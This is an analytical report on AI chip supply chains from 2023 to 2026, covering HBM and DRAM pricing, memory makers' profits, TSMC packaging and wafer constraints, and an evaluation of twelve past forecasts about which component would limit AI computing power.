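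A company without close competitors can charge far more than its costs even when it has plenty to sell, so a change in profits is better evidence of scarcity than their level. The same three companies dominated DRAM in 2023, when they were losing money, and in 2026, when they were making record profits, so market power alone can't explain the change.

TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50–60% in 2027 while the price more than doubles. This suggests that demand is growing faster than supply, because companies that use market power to raise prices usually hold back output. The suppliers could still be expanding more slowly than they would with more competitors.

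Bargaining power does affect what each customer pays. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference that SK Hynix had priced HBM4 at $32 per gigabyte for NVIDIA, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. If so, AMD pays 25% more than NVIDIA in the same shortage.

### Memory's share of component spending

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. For each chip from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch estimated the cost of the memory, the logic dies, the packaging and everything else, such as the substrate and power delivery. It then multiplied these costs by the number of chips made in each quarter.

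The first range in each cell below shows how far the share moves if only that part's cost is uncertain. The second shows how far it moves if that cost is at one extreme and all the others are at the opposite extreme.

| Part | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%; 42–62%) | 63% (60–67%; 54–73%) |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%; 10–20%) | 13% (10–16%; 9–19%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%; 12–27%) | 15% (11–19%; 9–22%) |
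| Other | 15% (13–18%; 11–21%) | 10% (8–10%; 7–12%) |

Memory's share of component spending very probably rose, because its estimated ranges for 2024 and 2025 overlap only if every cost estimate is wrong in the direction that shrinks the increase. The fall in packaging's share is less certain. Even if its share fell, spending on packaging probably doubled, from roughly $4 billion to $8 billion, because total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

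Memory can account for a larger share of a chip's cost without becoming scarcer. NVIDIA's B300 carries about twice as much HBM as its H200. Suppose a chip has $52 of memory for every $48 of other parts. If the amount of memory doubles at the same price per gigabyte and the other parts cost 27% more, memory's share rises to 63%, which matches Epoch AI's finding. Epoch AI attributes the increase to the larger amount of memory on each chip.

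A component's share of total cost is an even worse guide to scarcity than the change in that share. Memory was already the most expensive component in 2024, yet packaging was limiting output at the end of that year. A cheap part can also limit output, as with glass cloth.

Epoch's figures also end before the steepest price rises. If the price of HBM rose 2.2-fold and nothing else changed, its share would go from 63% to 79%. That increase would be better evidence of scarcity, because the amount of memory on each chip would be the same.

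### Profits along the supply chain

Companies report both gross margins, which deduct only the cost of production, and operating margins, which also deduct research and overheads. SK Hynix's operating margin of 80% therefore can't be compared directly with NVIDIA's gross margin of 75%, so the next table uses operating margins throughout. The recent figures come from Ganglani, NVIDIA and TSMC, and the earlier ones from the companies' annual accounts.

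| Company | 2023 | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | −24% | 80% (July–September 2026) |
| NVIDIA | 54% (year to January 2024) | 67% (August–October 2026) |
| TSMC | 43% | 60% (April–June 2026) |

All three companies became more profitable, but SK Hynix's margin rose by more than 100 percentage points and the others' by less than 20. Starting from 2023 exaggerates the difference because memory makers were in a slump that year. But SK Hynix's margin is also far above the 51% it reached in 2018, at the peak of an earlier boom, so this is more than an ordinary recovery.

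These profits show that memory is scarce, but not that HBM in particular is, since SK Hynix also sells ordinary DRAM and flash. In 2026 ordinary DRAM was more profitable than HBM. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites an August estimate that HBM's profitability was about 40 percentage points lower. The memory makers are short of wafer capacity, which they can use for either product.

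TSMC's wafers are probably scarcer than its profit margin suggests. On the July earnings call, an analyst asked C.C. Wei why TSMC had become less profitable than the memory companies. Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 67.7%), but wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much because his customers couldn't survive it. Restraint also benefits TSMC, because it needs customers to commit to its processes years ahead, and very high prices would push them towards Samsung and Intel.

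TSMC's gross margin can fall during a shortage. In July the company forecast a small decline, to 65–67%, for the following quarter because starting N2 production would lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The memory shortage has hardly affected NVIDIA's profit margin yet, although in theory a severe shortage of one part should also force the chip designer to give up more of its profit to that part's supplier. NVIDIA's gross margin was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% a year later. In between, it had forecast 74% and warned that rising memory costs would hurt margins, according to S&P Global (2026). Its margin held up partly because of its market power and partly because, for most of 2026, it was buying HBM at pre-shortage prices.

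### How HBM became cheaper than ordinary memory

HBM suppliers and their customers usually settle prices a year at a time. NVIDIA began talks about 2026 supply in May 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Buyers had more bargaining power then, and initial 2026 prices for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, were well below 2025 prices. In September, TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* still forecast a price war. Samsung had just qualified its HBM3E with a major customer, which made extra supply look likely.

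Epoch estimates that HBM supply was tight from the first quarter of 2025 onward, and that the four largest chip designers used nearly all of it in the second half of that year. Yet anyone relying on the price talks in mid-2025 would have expected HBM to become plentiful soon. Suppliers later renegotiated some of the cheapest contracts, but TrendForce still expected HBM3E prices to rise only slightly in 2026.

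Ordinary DRAM prices reset every quarter, so they reacted much sooner. In January 2026, S&P Global collected analysts' forecasts of how much each company's average price would rise that year.

| Company | HBM | Ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 8% | 116% |
| SK Hynix | 1% | 78% |
| Micron | 22% | 54% |

This reversed the usual order of profitability, because HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. A wafer of HBM therefore brings in more money only if HBM costs more than three times as much per bit. It used to cost four to five times as much as DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current servers. At 4.5 times the price per bit, an HBM wafer brings in 50% more than a DDR5 wafer, while at 1.5 times it brings in half as much.

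DDR5 overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Kim's *General-Purpose DRAM Surpasses HBM Margin Rates* (2026) reports that a 64-gigabyte server module cost $1,200 to $1,300 by the end of May. That is about $2.40 per gigabit, over 40% more than the average price per gigabit of HBM in 2026. At those prices, an HBM wafer would bring in roughly a quarter as much revenue as a DDR5 wafer, or somewhat more after allowing for the other parts on the module.

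The low price of HBM made the shortage worse. Chiam and colleagues pointed out in March that memory makers no longer had a financial reason to start extra HBM wafers. Some had already moved capacity to DDR5 by December 2025. But memory makers kept producing HBM because they had contracts to honour and could expect much better terms in the next round. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027.

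After talks that had stalled in June, SK Hynix told investors on 28 October that it had agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers and that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow meaningfully (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). The gap will probably narrow but not close, because even at $3.70 per gigabit, an HBM wafer would bring in only about half as much as a DDR5 wafer at May 2026 prices.

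Newer products account for little of the forecast 122% increase in the average price. HBM4 makes up 31% of shipments in 2026 and costs at least $2.05 per gigabit, so the rest averages about $1.50. 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) also gives a price of about $1.50 for HBM3E. If both prices stayed the same and HBM4's share rose to 51%, as TrendForce expects for 2027, the average would rise by about 7%. The rest of the increase has to come mainly from suppliers charging more for the same kinds of memory.

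Forecasts of that increase varied widely. In August, Goldman Sachs expected the average HBM price to rise by 44% in 2027, to $17 per gigabyte, according to Money Today (2026), while UBS expected a 79% rise. Goldman estimated the 2027 HBM market at $116 billion in August and $200 billion by November. It probably raised its estimate because contract talks had shown how much buyers were willing to pay, as the shortage can't have changed that much in three months.

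### What a doubling of HBM prices would do to demand

The price of a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 could rise from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027, according to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), which cites the Korea Economic Daily. The figures are secondhand but plausible. A stack holds 288 gigabits, so $1,300 is $4.51 per gigabit, within TrendForce's range of $3 to $5.50 for HBM4.

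The memory for a chip with eight stacks would rise in cost from $4,800 to $10,400, an increase of $5,600. The increase would be between $2,100 and $7,900 using TrendForce's range, and about $4,400 at the $32 per gigabyte that Cantor reports for NVIDIA.

How much the customer pays depends on NVIDIA, which reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. The table assumes that servers cost about $55,600 per GPU ($4 million for a rack of 72) and that a finished data centre costs about $129,000 per GPU, based on the IEA's estimate of $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt.

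| What NVIDIA does | Extra price per GPU | Increase in data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the extra memory cost | $0 | 0% |
| Passes on exactly the extra cost | $5,600 | 4% |
| Raises server prices by 15% | $8,300 | 6% |
| Raises prices enough to keep a 75% gross margin | $22,400 | 17% |

If cloud companies have fixed budgets, they buy about 1% fewer GPUs for each 1% rise in total cost. Demand would then fall by about 4% if NVIDIA passed on only the extra memory cost, and by around 15% if it raised prices enough to keep its profit margin unchanged.

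Even then, NVIDIA might not ship fewer chips. In August its customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double, while its latest estimate is that it can supply enough to grow by about 75%. Demand would have to fall by roughly an eighth before NVIDIA had unsold chips. If buyers' budgets are fixed, only the last case in the table would cut demand that much. If buyers were twice as sensitive to cost, the reported 15% rise would be about enough to do so. TrendForce expects AI chip shipments to grow by 54% in 2027 despite its price forecast.

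Expensive HBM is more likely to reduce the memory on each chip. TrendForce estimates that 8-die stacks will cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than 12-die stacks, because each stack needs a base die whatever its height (박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). If a 12-die stack costs $1,300, an 8-die stack made with the same dies would cost about $1,000. Switching to the shorter stacks would save roughly $2,400 on a chip with eight stacks but reduce its memory by a third.

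Besides its HBM, each Rubin GPU comes with 768 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, as much as twelve of the 64-gigabyte server modules. At the May price, those modules would cost about $15,000, more than the GPU's HBM would at its 2027 price. NVIDIA uses a different kind of DRAM and probably pays less, but a customer's costs could rise considerably even if HBM prices didn't.

### Signs to read alongside prices

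Where sellers hold prices down, a shortage leads to waiting and rationing. **Lead times** are therefore more informative than prices for TSMC's wafers, and also for glass cloth, whose price hardly matters to buyers. The share of an order that suppliers can fill also indicates scarcity. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* reports that memory makers could supply only about 60% of the low-power DRAM that NVIDIA wanted for its CPUs. Both measures exaggerate a shortage when customers order early or order twice. But NVIDIA also cut the amount of this memory per module so that it could ship more CPUs, which it would not have needed to do if its orders had been inflated.

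Prepayments and binding commitments are credible signs of scarcity because buyers can lose money on them if the shortage ends. NVIDIA's supply commitments reached $390 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and the company attributed the increase mainly to multi-year purchases of memory. The $111 billion increase is almost as much as NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter, though some of it may reflect higher prices rather than larger orders. Offers to pay for new capacity are stronger evidence. Epoch AI reports that customers offered to fund production lines and even EUV machines for SK Hynix, which would make little sense if they could get enough memory by paying more for existing output.

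**Inventories** help show whether a part is scarce only if it is clear who holds them and why. TSMC's inventory grew from 80 to 87 days' worth in the second quarter of 2026, during a shortage, because it was starting up N2 production. Unsold HBM at SK Hynix would suggest a glut, while the same stacks in NVIDIA's warehouse could mean that NVIDIA was short of processors or packaging.

**GPU rents** measure what computing power that is already running is worth to the people who use it. Rents for old chips are especially useful because they can show whether customers can get enough new ones. If a new GPU does three times as much work as a Hopper and rents for $6 an hour (illustrative figures), nobody who can get the new one should pay more than about $2 an hour for the Hopper. A Hopper rent of $3 would therefore mean that customers can't get enough new GPUs. A power shortage also raises rents,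 so it is best to compare rents with the prices of parts.

| GPU rents | Prices of parts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Parts are limiting supply |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Power or buildings are the limit, or yearly contracts are hiding a shortage of parts |
| Falling | Rising | Contracts haven't caught up with a slowdown, or other industries are bidding for the parts |
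| Falling | Falling | Supply has caught up, or demand for AI has weakened |

Published rents usually cover GPUs available on demand, which are a small part of the market because large customers sign long contracts. These rents therefore exaggerate swings, as spot prices for memory do. 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026) cites an estimate by the Chinese broker Sinolink that HBM outside long-term contracts was selling for four to five times the contract price. A stack with a contract price of $600 would then cost $2,400 to $3,000, though few stacks are sold outside long-term contracts.

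Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were rising even for Hopper GPUs in March 2026. DRAM prices were also climbing steeply, so that month belongs in the first row of the table. Someone looking only at the contract price of HBM would have put it in the second row.

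## Forecasts since 2023 checked against what happened

People drew the wrong conclusions from HBM contract prices in mid-2025, and they would have done the same with most of the forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. Some forecasters were wrong about which component would limit supply. Others got the component right but misjudged when its shortage would end or how much computing power AI companies would buy.

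The table lists twelve forecasts. Four of them run to 2028 or later, so for those the table gives progress so far.

| Who | When | Forecast | Due | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | July 2023 | CoWoS shortage eases | End of 2024 | Still severe in early 2025 | Date |
| TSMC | July 2023 | AI processors grow from 6% of revenue to the low teens | 2028 | Mid-teens in 2024 | Demand |
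| Elon Musk | August 2023 | US goes from a chip shortage to an electricity shortage | August 2025 | Memory was the tighter limit | Component |
| Elon Musk | Early 2024 | Too little electricity to run all the chips | 2025 | True of some owners, but memory limited the total | Component |
| TSMC | April 2024 | AI processors exceed 20% of revenue | 2028 | High teens in 2025 | Demand |
| TSMC | July 2024 | CoWoS supply meets demand | 2025 or 2026 | Some easing in 2025; limiting customers in July 2026 | Date |
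| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Packaging and HBM limit GPU output more than wafers do | Near term | True in 2025; wafers also short in 2026 | None at first |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | US AI data centres reach about 30 gigawatts | 2030 | Perhaps 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025 | Demand |
| Morgan Stanley | September 2024 | Large HBM surplus; ordinary DRAM declines | 2024 to 2026 | HBM short from early 2025; DRAM prices soared | Demand |
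| Other analysts | September 2024 | No HBM oversupply soon | No date | None appeared | None |
| TSMC | Early 2025 | AI accelerator revenue grows by about 45% a year | 2029 | TSMC raised the rate to the mid-to-high 50s within a year | Demand |
| Goldman Sachs | July 2025 | HBM oversupply, with prices about 10% lower | 2026 | Severe shortage; prices flat or slightly higher | Demand |

### TSMC's receding date for packaging

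TSMC (2023) told analysts in July that the CoWoS shortage would ease "probably towards the end of next year". A year later, C.C. Wei of TSMC (2024) hoped to balance supply and demand "sometime in 2025 or 2026". The expected wait had grown from about 17 months to as many as 29. On TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei gave no date, saying only that the company was working very hard to narrow the gap.

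Epoch AI found that the packaging shortage eased during 2025, but Wei still called packaging very tight that October, so whether the July 2024 forecast failed depends on which account is right. Wei said in July 2024 that the shortage "will limit my customers' growth", and he used almost the same words two years later.

TSMC missed its first target date even though CoWoS capacity grew about 2.6 times in 2024, more than the doubling it had promised. The date was reasonable given the demand TSMC expected. Suppose that at the end of 2023 customers wanted 130 packages for every 100 TSMC could make. If demand had grown by 50% in 2024, the rate TSMC was forecasting for AI processors, it would have reached 195, and doubling capacity to 200 would have been enough.

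Demand grew much faster than that. AI processors rose from about 6% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 to the mid-teens in 2024. Total revenue grew 30%, so revenue from AI processors roughly tripled. In the example, demand would have reached at least 390, while actual capacity was 260.

The gap widened in 2025, when AI processors' share of TSMC's revenue was a percentage in the high teens (TSMC, 2026). If that means 18%, revenue from AI processors was about 5.3 times its level two years earlier, whereas growth of 50% a year would have made it 2.25 times. TSMC has changed its definition of these products slightly, but not enough to explain the difference.

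TSMC revised its forecasts mostly by starting from a higher base. In April 2024, after predicting that AI revenue would more than double that year, TSMC (2024) again forecast growth of 50% a year. In early 2025 it forecast annual growth in the mid-40% range. Each time, it treated the latest jump as exceptional and expected growth to return to about 50%. By July 2026, Wei of TSMC (2026) would no longer give analysts a figure because the estimate kept rising.

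### Musk's electricity shortage

China Daily (2023) reported in August that Elon Musk expected the United States to go from a silicon shortage to an electricity shortage within two years. At a conference in early 2024, covered in New Atlas' *Elon Musk*, he predicted that transformers, which reduce the voltage of grid power, would run short next, and that in 2025 companies would be unable to find enough electricity for all their chips. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that this electricity shortage would come "maybe even later this year", according to Fortune (2026).

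Musk was partly right. Buyers now wait two to three years for a transformer, and in late 2025 Microsoft had chips without powered buildings to put them in. But the four largest chip designers were then using nearly all the HBM the memory companies could make. More electricity would have let some owners switch on chips they already had, but it would not have added much to the number of chips.

His mistake was to expect far too many chips. He said that the AI computing power coming online seemed to be growing tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year. At that rate, electricity would have run out. Spending on chip components by the four largest designers grew about 2.4 times between 2024 and 2025. Chips also became more powerful, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

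Musk was also urging industry to build more generators and transformers. Such a warning can help prevent the shortage it predicts, so its accuracy is hard to judge. He had a commercial interest too, since Tesla sells batteries and solar equipment.

### Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), the most detailed of the twelve forecasts, examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold each year. On that trend, the largest training run in 2030 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The paper estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

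| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with US sites linked together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch produced these ranges with the same kind of simulation it used in its later study of component use, except that it linked inputs that were likely to move together. For example, it assumed that fast growth in GPU production would tend to come with fast growth in power supply, because the same investment boom would drive both.

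Epoch assumed that GPU production would grow by 30 to 100% a year, based mainly on plans for CoWoS and HBM and on forecasts from TSMC and AMD. Its middle estimate was that production by 2030 would make the equivalent of 100 million H100s, NVIDIA's leading GPU in 2023, available for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

Epoch estimated the electricity available for AI by projecting the capacity of all US data centres and subtracting what uses other than AI would need. At 15% growth a year, total capacity would rise from about 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The amount left is sensitive to the growth rate. On Epoch's starting figures, before rounding, AI would have about 12 gigawatts at 10% growth, 34 at 15% and 61 at 20%.

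Epoch concluded that electricity was likely to limit training first, followed by chips. So far chips have been the tighter limit, but this doesn't refute the study, which estimated how large a training run one company could manage in 2030, not how many accelerators the world can make in 2026. The ranges for electricity and chips also overlap so much that the ranking was never very certain, and Epoch said that electricity supply might be easier to expand.

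The assumptions about growth are easier to check. The table compares the levels they implied with later estimates.

| Input | Epoch's assumption | Implied level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 60% a year after 2024 | 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | About 130,000 |
| HBM | 45–60% a year | $26–29 billion in 2025 | $35 billion |
| US AI data centres | 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 | 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | About 15, if the US has half the world's capacity |

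All three grew faster than Epoch assumed. The HBM comparison is the weakest because it compares growth in volume with growth in revenue, which also depends on price. Epoch's wide range for GPU production, 30 to 100% growth a year, was more accurate than its individual assumptions. CoWoS capacity grew by about 86% a year from the end of 2024, which is toward the upper end of that range.

The power figures are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI later estimated US capacity at about 5 gigawatts, a level it would have reached in spring 2025 at the 2024 study's growth rate. Epoch now estimates 30 gigawatts worldwide for the end of 2025. Some of the gap between 6.5 and 15 gigawatts may therefore come from undercounting in the earlier estimates, and the rest from faster construction.

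Epoch's error on chips came partly from TSMC's forecast that AI demand would grow by 50% a year. Epoch subtracted expected price rises from that figure to get volume growth of about 35%. When forecasters rely on one another's forecasts like this, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

The study also judged wafers "not likely to be the primary limiting factor", which was correct through 2025. It said GPUs could plausibly come to dominate TSMC's most advanced processes, as Apple had dominated N3 in 2023, but left that possibility out of its main projection. It expected data-centre GPUs to use about 20% of leading-edge wafers, whereas AI products of all kinds took nearly 60% of N3 in 2026.

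None of the twelve forecasts named N3 wafers as the next limit, although TSMC had given some hints. In April 2024 it was planning to convert 5-nanometre tools to N3 because it expected strong demand for several years. In July it said it might convert more, and Wei described N2 capacity as very tight more than a year before production began. By October 2025 he was describing both wafer and packaging capacity as very tight.

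### Two warnings of an HBM glut

In *Winter Looms*, published in September 2024, Morgan Stanley expected HBM supply that year to exceed demand by two thirds and ordinary DRAM to decline through 2026, according to TrendForce (2024). TrendForce puts the supply figure at 250 billion gigabits and the demand figure at 150 billion. Both are probably ten times too high, since demand in 2026 was only about 35 billion, but this wouldn't affect the ratio. Such slips are easy to make when translating from Korean, which counts large numbers in units of 100 million.

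Morgan Stanley cut its rating on SK Hynix by two levels and its share price target from 260,000 won to 120,000. The shares fell by as much as 11%, according to Bloomberg's *SK Hynix Shares Tumble on Double Downgrade at Morgan Stanley* (2024). They reached 300,000 won in July 2025, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

Morgan Stanley misjudged both supply and demand. It attributed the surplus it expected largely to Samsung's expansion, but Samsung needed another year to qualify its HBM3E with a major customer. It also expected growth in AI investment by ten large technology companies to slow from 52% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Critics pointed to a Bloomberg forecast of 13.4% for a similar group. Spending on chip components more than doubled in 2025, so both forecasts were probably far too low.

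The critics were still right about HBM. *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley’s chip winter view; oversupply unlikely* (Shim and Bae, 2024) quoted analysts who thought a surplus was unlikely soon. Industry insiders gave a good reason: suppliers make HBM to order.

Goldman Sachs made a milder version of the same mistake in July 2025. According to TrendForce, it expected HBM prices to fall by about 10% in 2026 as more suppliers competed for NVIDIA's orders. It downgraded SK Hynix only to neutral, and its target of 310,000 won was above the share price at the time (Investing.com, *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix slides on Goldman Sachs downgrade*, 2025).

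Goldman's price forecast wasn't far off. The first contracts for 2026 set lower prices, and by January analysts expected the year's average to be flat or somewhat higher. Its forecast of oversupply was badly wrong. According to DIGITIMES, Goldman expected oversupply in all three of its scenarios, which differed in how soon Samsung would qualify its HBM4. None of them allowed for AI demand growing faster than expected. A year later, according to a summary of its equity research, Goldman thought HBM prices might double in 2027.

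### Why demand was the most common error

Ten of the twelve forecasts contained a clear error. Six underestimated demand, two gave the wrong dates and two named the wrong limiting component. Both wrong dates were TSMC's and also came from underestimating demand, so that mistake caused eight of the ten errors. TSMC has a lot of weight in this count because it made five of the forecasts, but Epoch AI, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also expected too little demand.

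Forecasts named the wrong component less often, but underestimating demand growth can cause that error too. If AI demand had grown by only 50% a year, accelerators would have used a modest share of N3 wafers for much longer, and Epoch's judgment about wafers might have held until 2030.

Correcting for this by adding a fixed amount to every new demand forecast would be a mistake, because all twelve forecasts come from a single boom. When the previous boom ended, demand for both substrates and memory was weaker than expected.

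### Interests and memorable mistakes

In September 2024 Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had sold all their HBM through 2025. Suppliers gain from talk of shortage, but these statements proved more accurate than Morgan Stanley's forecast.

TSMC repeatedly predicted that the packaging shortage would end sooner than it did and that its AI revenue would grow more slowly than it did. It had an incentive to make both errors, because admitting to a long shortage encourages customers to look for alternatives, and low forecasts are easier to beat. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said of its growth forecasts that "we used to be conservative, you know that".

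Buyers' interests depend on what they are negotiating. Suppliers are more likely to accept a lower HBM price from NVIDIA for next year if they expect a glut, but more likely to build the factories it wants if they expect a shortage. Cloud companies had a similar reason to tell TSMC in January 2026 that its silicon, rather than electricity, was the bottleneck.

Investment banks' forecasts were unstable even though the banks don't sell chips. Morgan Stanley reversed its view of SK Hynix within three months, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade*.

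The forecasts people remember are also a poor sample. Morgan Stanley's warning is well known because it moved the share price sharply and then proved wrong. Few people remember the prediction by Unimicron's chairman that substrate shortages were unlikely to return until early 2026, which was about right. Vague forecasts can't be checked. The twelve forecasts in the table therefore show how large the errors can be, but not how often forecasters are wrong in general.

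### How much weight a three-year forecast deserves

After two years, TSMC's AI revenue was about 2.4 times what its 2023 forecast implied, US data-centre capacity was about 2.3 times the level on Epoch's path, and CoWoS capacity was about 1.5 times the forecast level. If errors keep compounding at these rates, a three-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of 1.8 to 3.6. A forecast of AI hardware demand in 2029 should therefore have a range at least that wide, and it should extend below the central estimate as well as above it.

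Forecasts of when factories will open have been much better. The next table uses dates from TSMC's calls.

| Project | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of N2 production | 2025 (made in July 2023) | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| First Arizona fab | 2025 (made in July 2023) | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| First Japanese fab | Late 2024 (made in July 2023) | Late 2024 |
| Second Arizona fab | 2028 (made in April 2024) | Now due in the second half of 2027 |

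These dates were right to within about a year. They were easier to predict because TSMC was already building its first fabs in Arizona and Japan, and had just postponed the Arizona date because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install equipment. Predicting what a fab will make is harder. In April 2024 TSMC planned to use its second Japanese fab for older processes, with 6- and 7-nanometre the most advanced. It now plans to make 3-nanometre (N3) wafers there.

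A forecast made in late 2026 that a particular factory will open in 2028 or 2029 deserves considerable weight if construction has begun. It sets a fairly reliable limit on how much supply can arrive before then. A forecast of when a shortage will end deserves much less weight, because the end of a shortage also depends on demand. In July 2023, a forecast that packaging would still be short three years later would have been more accurate than TSMC's.

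The least reliable forecasts are those that name a single component as the limit three years ahead. Between 2023 and 2026, the main shortage shifted from packaging to memory, and memory was still scarce when wafers and packaging became scarce too. A confident claim that one component will limit AI computing power in 2029 deserves only a little more weight than the assumption that memory, wafers, packaging and power are equally likely to be the limit.

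## The stages compared, with forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Most past forecasts misjudged demand, so asking which stage would run short at each level of demand is more useful than naming one bottleneck in advance. The table compares how fast suppliers can expand each stage and how much of it AI already uses. The 2025 shares come from Epoch AI, and the N3 shares from Chiam and colleagues.

| Stage | Time to add capacity | Main suppliers | AI's share of use | Substitutes | Announced or forecast growth |
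|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 6–9 months for tools in a finished building; 3 years for a new plant to ramp up | TSMC, then a few others | Over 90% of CoWoS in 2025 | Outside packagers; EMIB; panels from late 2028 | About 40% a year from end of 2026 to 2028 |
| HBM | More than 3 years on an empty site | Three | Over 90% of HBM, which uses about 22% of DRAM wafers | Shorter or slower stacks; DRAM wafers from phones and PCs | Shipments up 50–60% in 2027 |
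| Leading-edge logic | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to ramp up | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | About 12% of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025; just under 60% of N3 in 2026 and 86% in 2027 | N2; phone makers' wafers | Four more N3 fabs by 2028; N2 to more than double in 2027 |
| Package substrates | 1–2 years at some sites, over 3 at others | At least six | No reliable figure | PC substrate lines | About 36% a year for NVIDIA |
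| Lasers | 3–5 years | Two | No reliable figure | Copper; faster lasers; fewer links | No industry total |
| Electricity and buildings | Under a year for some buildings, up to 10 years for a grid connection | Many | All data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity | On-site gas; batteries; other regions | 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030 |

### Why shared stages run short later

Packaging and HBM, which work almost entirely for AI, ran short first. N3 wafers followed once AI had taken over most of them. A simple sum shows why AI's share matters so much. Suppose AI's need for a part grows by 80% a year and total supply grows by 25%. If AI starts with a share *s* of the supply, it will need all of it after

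ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(1.8/1.25) years.

That takes less than four months at a share of 90%, as with CoWoS. It takes about 17 months at 60%, as with N3 in 2026, and just over four years at 22%, which is HBM's share of DRAM wafers.

AI used 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025 and should have had almost six years of room to grow, but wafers were scarce a year later. The accelerator designers had all moved to N3, so they had little use for the wafers made on older processes that were counted in the total. Sharing a production stage with other customers protects AI buyers from shortages only if they can use the capacity those customers give up.

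Older fabs are a poor substitute because they make weaker chips. Large models must then be spread across more chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Dylan Patel makes this point in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. He says Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper at running some models, although the two use similar manufacturing processes. Similarly, replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would yield up to four times as many bits per wafer, but the same length of chip edge would carry only about a twentieth of the data per second.

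Patel also thinks AI has taken nearly all the capacity it can from phones and PCs, since NVIDIA is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His argument is convincing for N3 but less so for DRAM, because in the same interview he says consumer devices still use more than half of all memory. He also expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. A fall that large would free many DRAM wafers, but it is much steeper than the 10–15% fall in consumer devices that his colleagues at SemiAnalysis used as their base case for 2026.

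### How many gigawatts each stage could supply in 2027

Wafers, memory stacks and power stations are easier to compare when converted into gigawatts of new accelerators a year. A widely repeated estimate from Patel's interview is that a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. He also included 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and put the cost of the whole gigawatt at roughly $50 billion. He didn't say how many of the N3 wafers were for GPUs and how many for the CPUs and network chips around them.

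The logic figure agrees with the 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer implied by Chiam and colleagues, but both come from SemiAnalysis, so neither independently confirms the other. Another analyst, Ben Bajarin, estimates about 50,000 logic and 140,000 DRAM wafers, according to Smith's article *Terafab's 1GW AI Compute Ambition Requires ~190,000 Wafer Starts Per Month*. The article gives these as monthly rates, which would make sense only for factories that supplied a new gigawatt every month. Over a year, they would total 2.3 million wafers, ten times Patel's figure.

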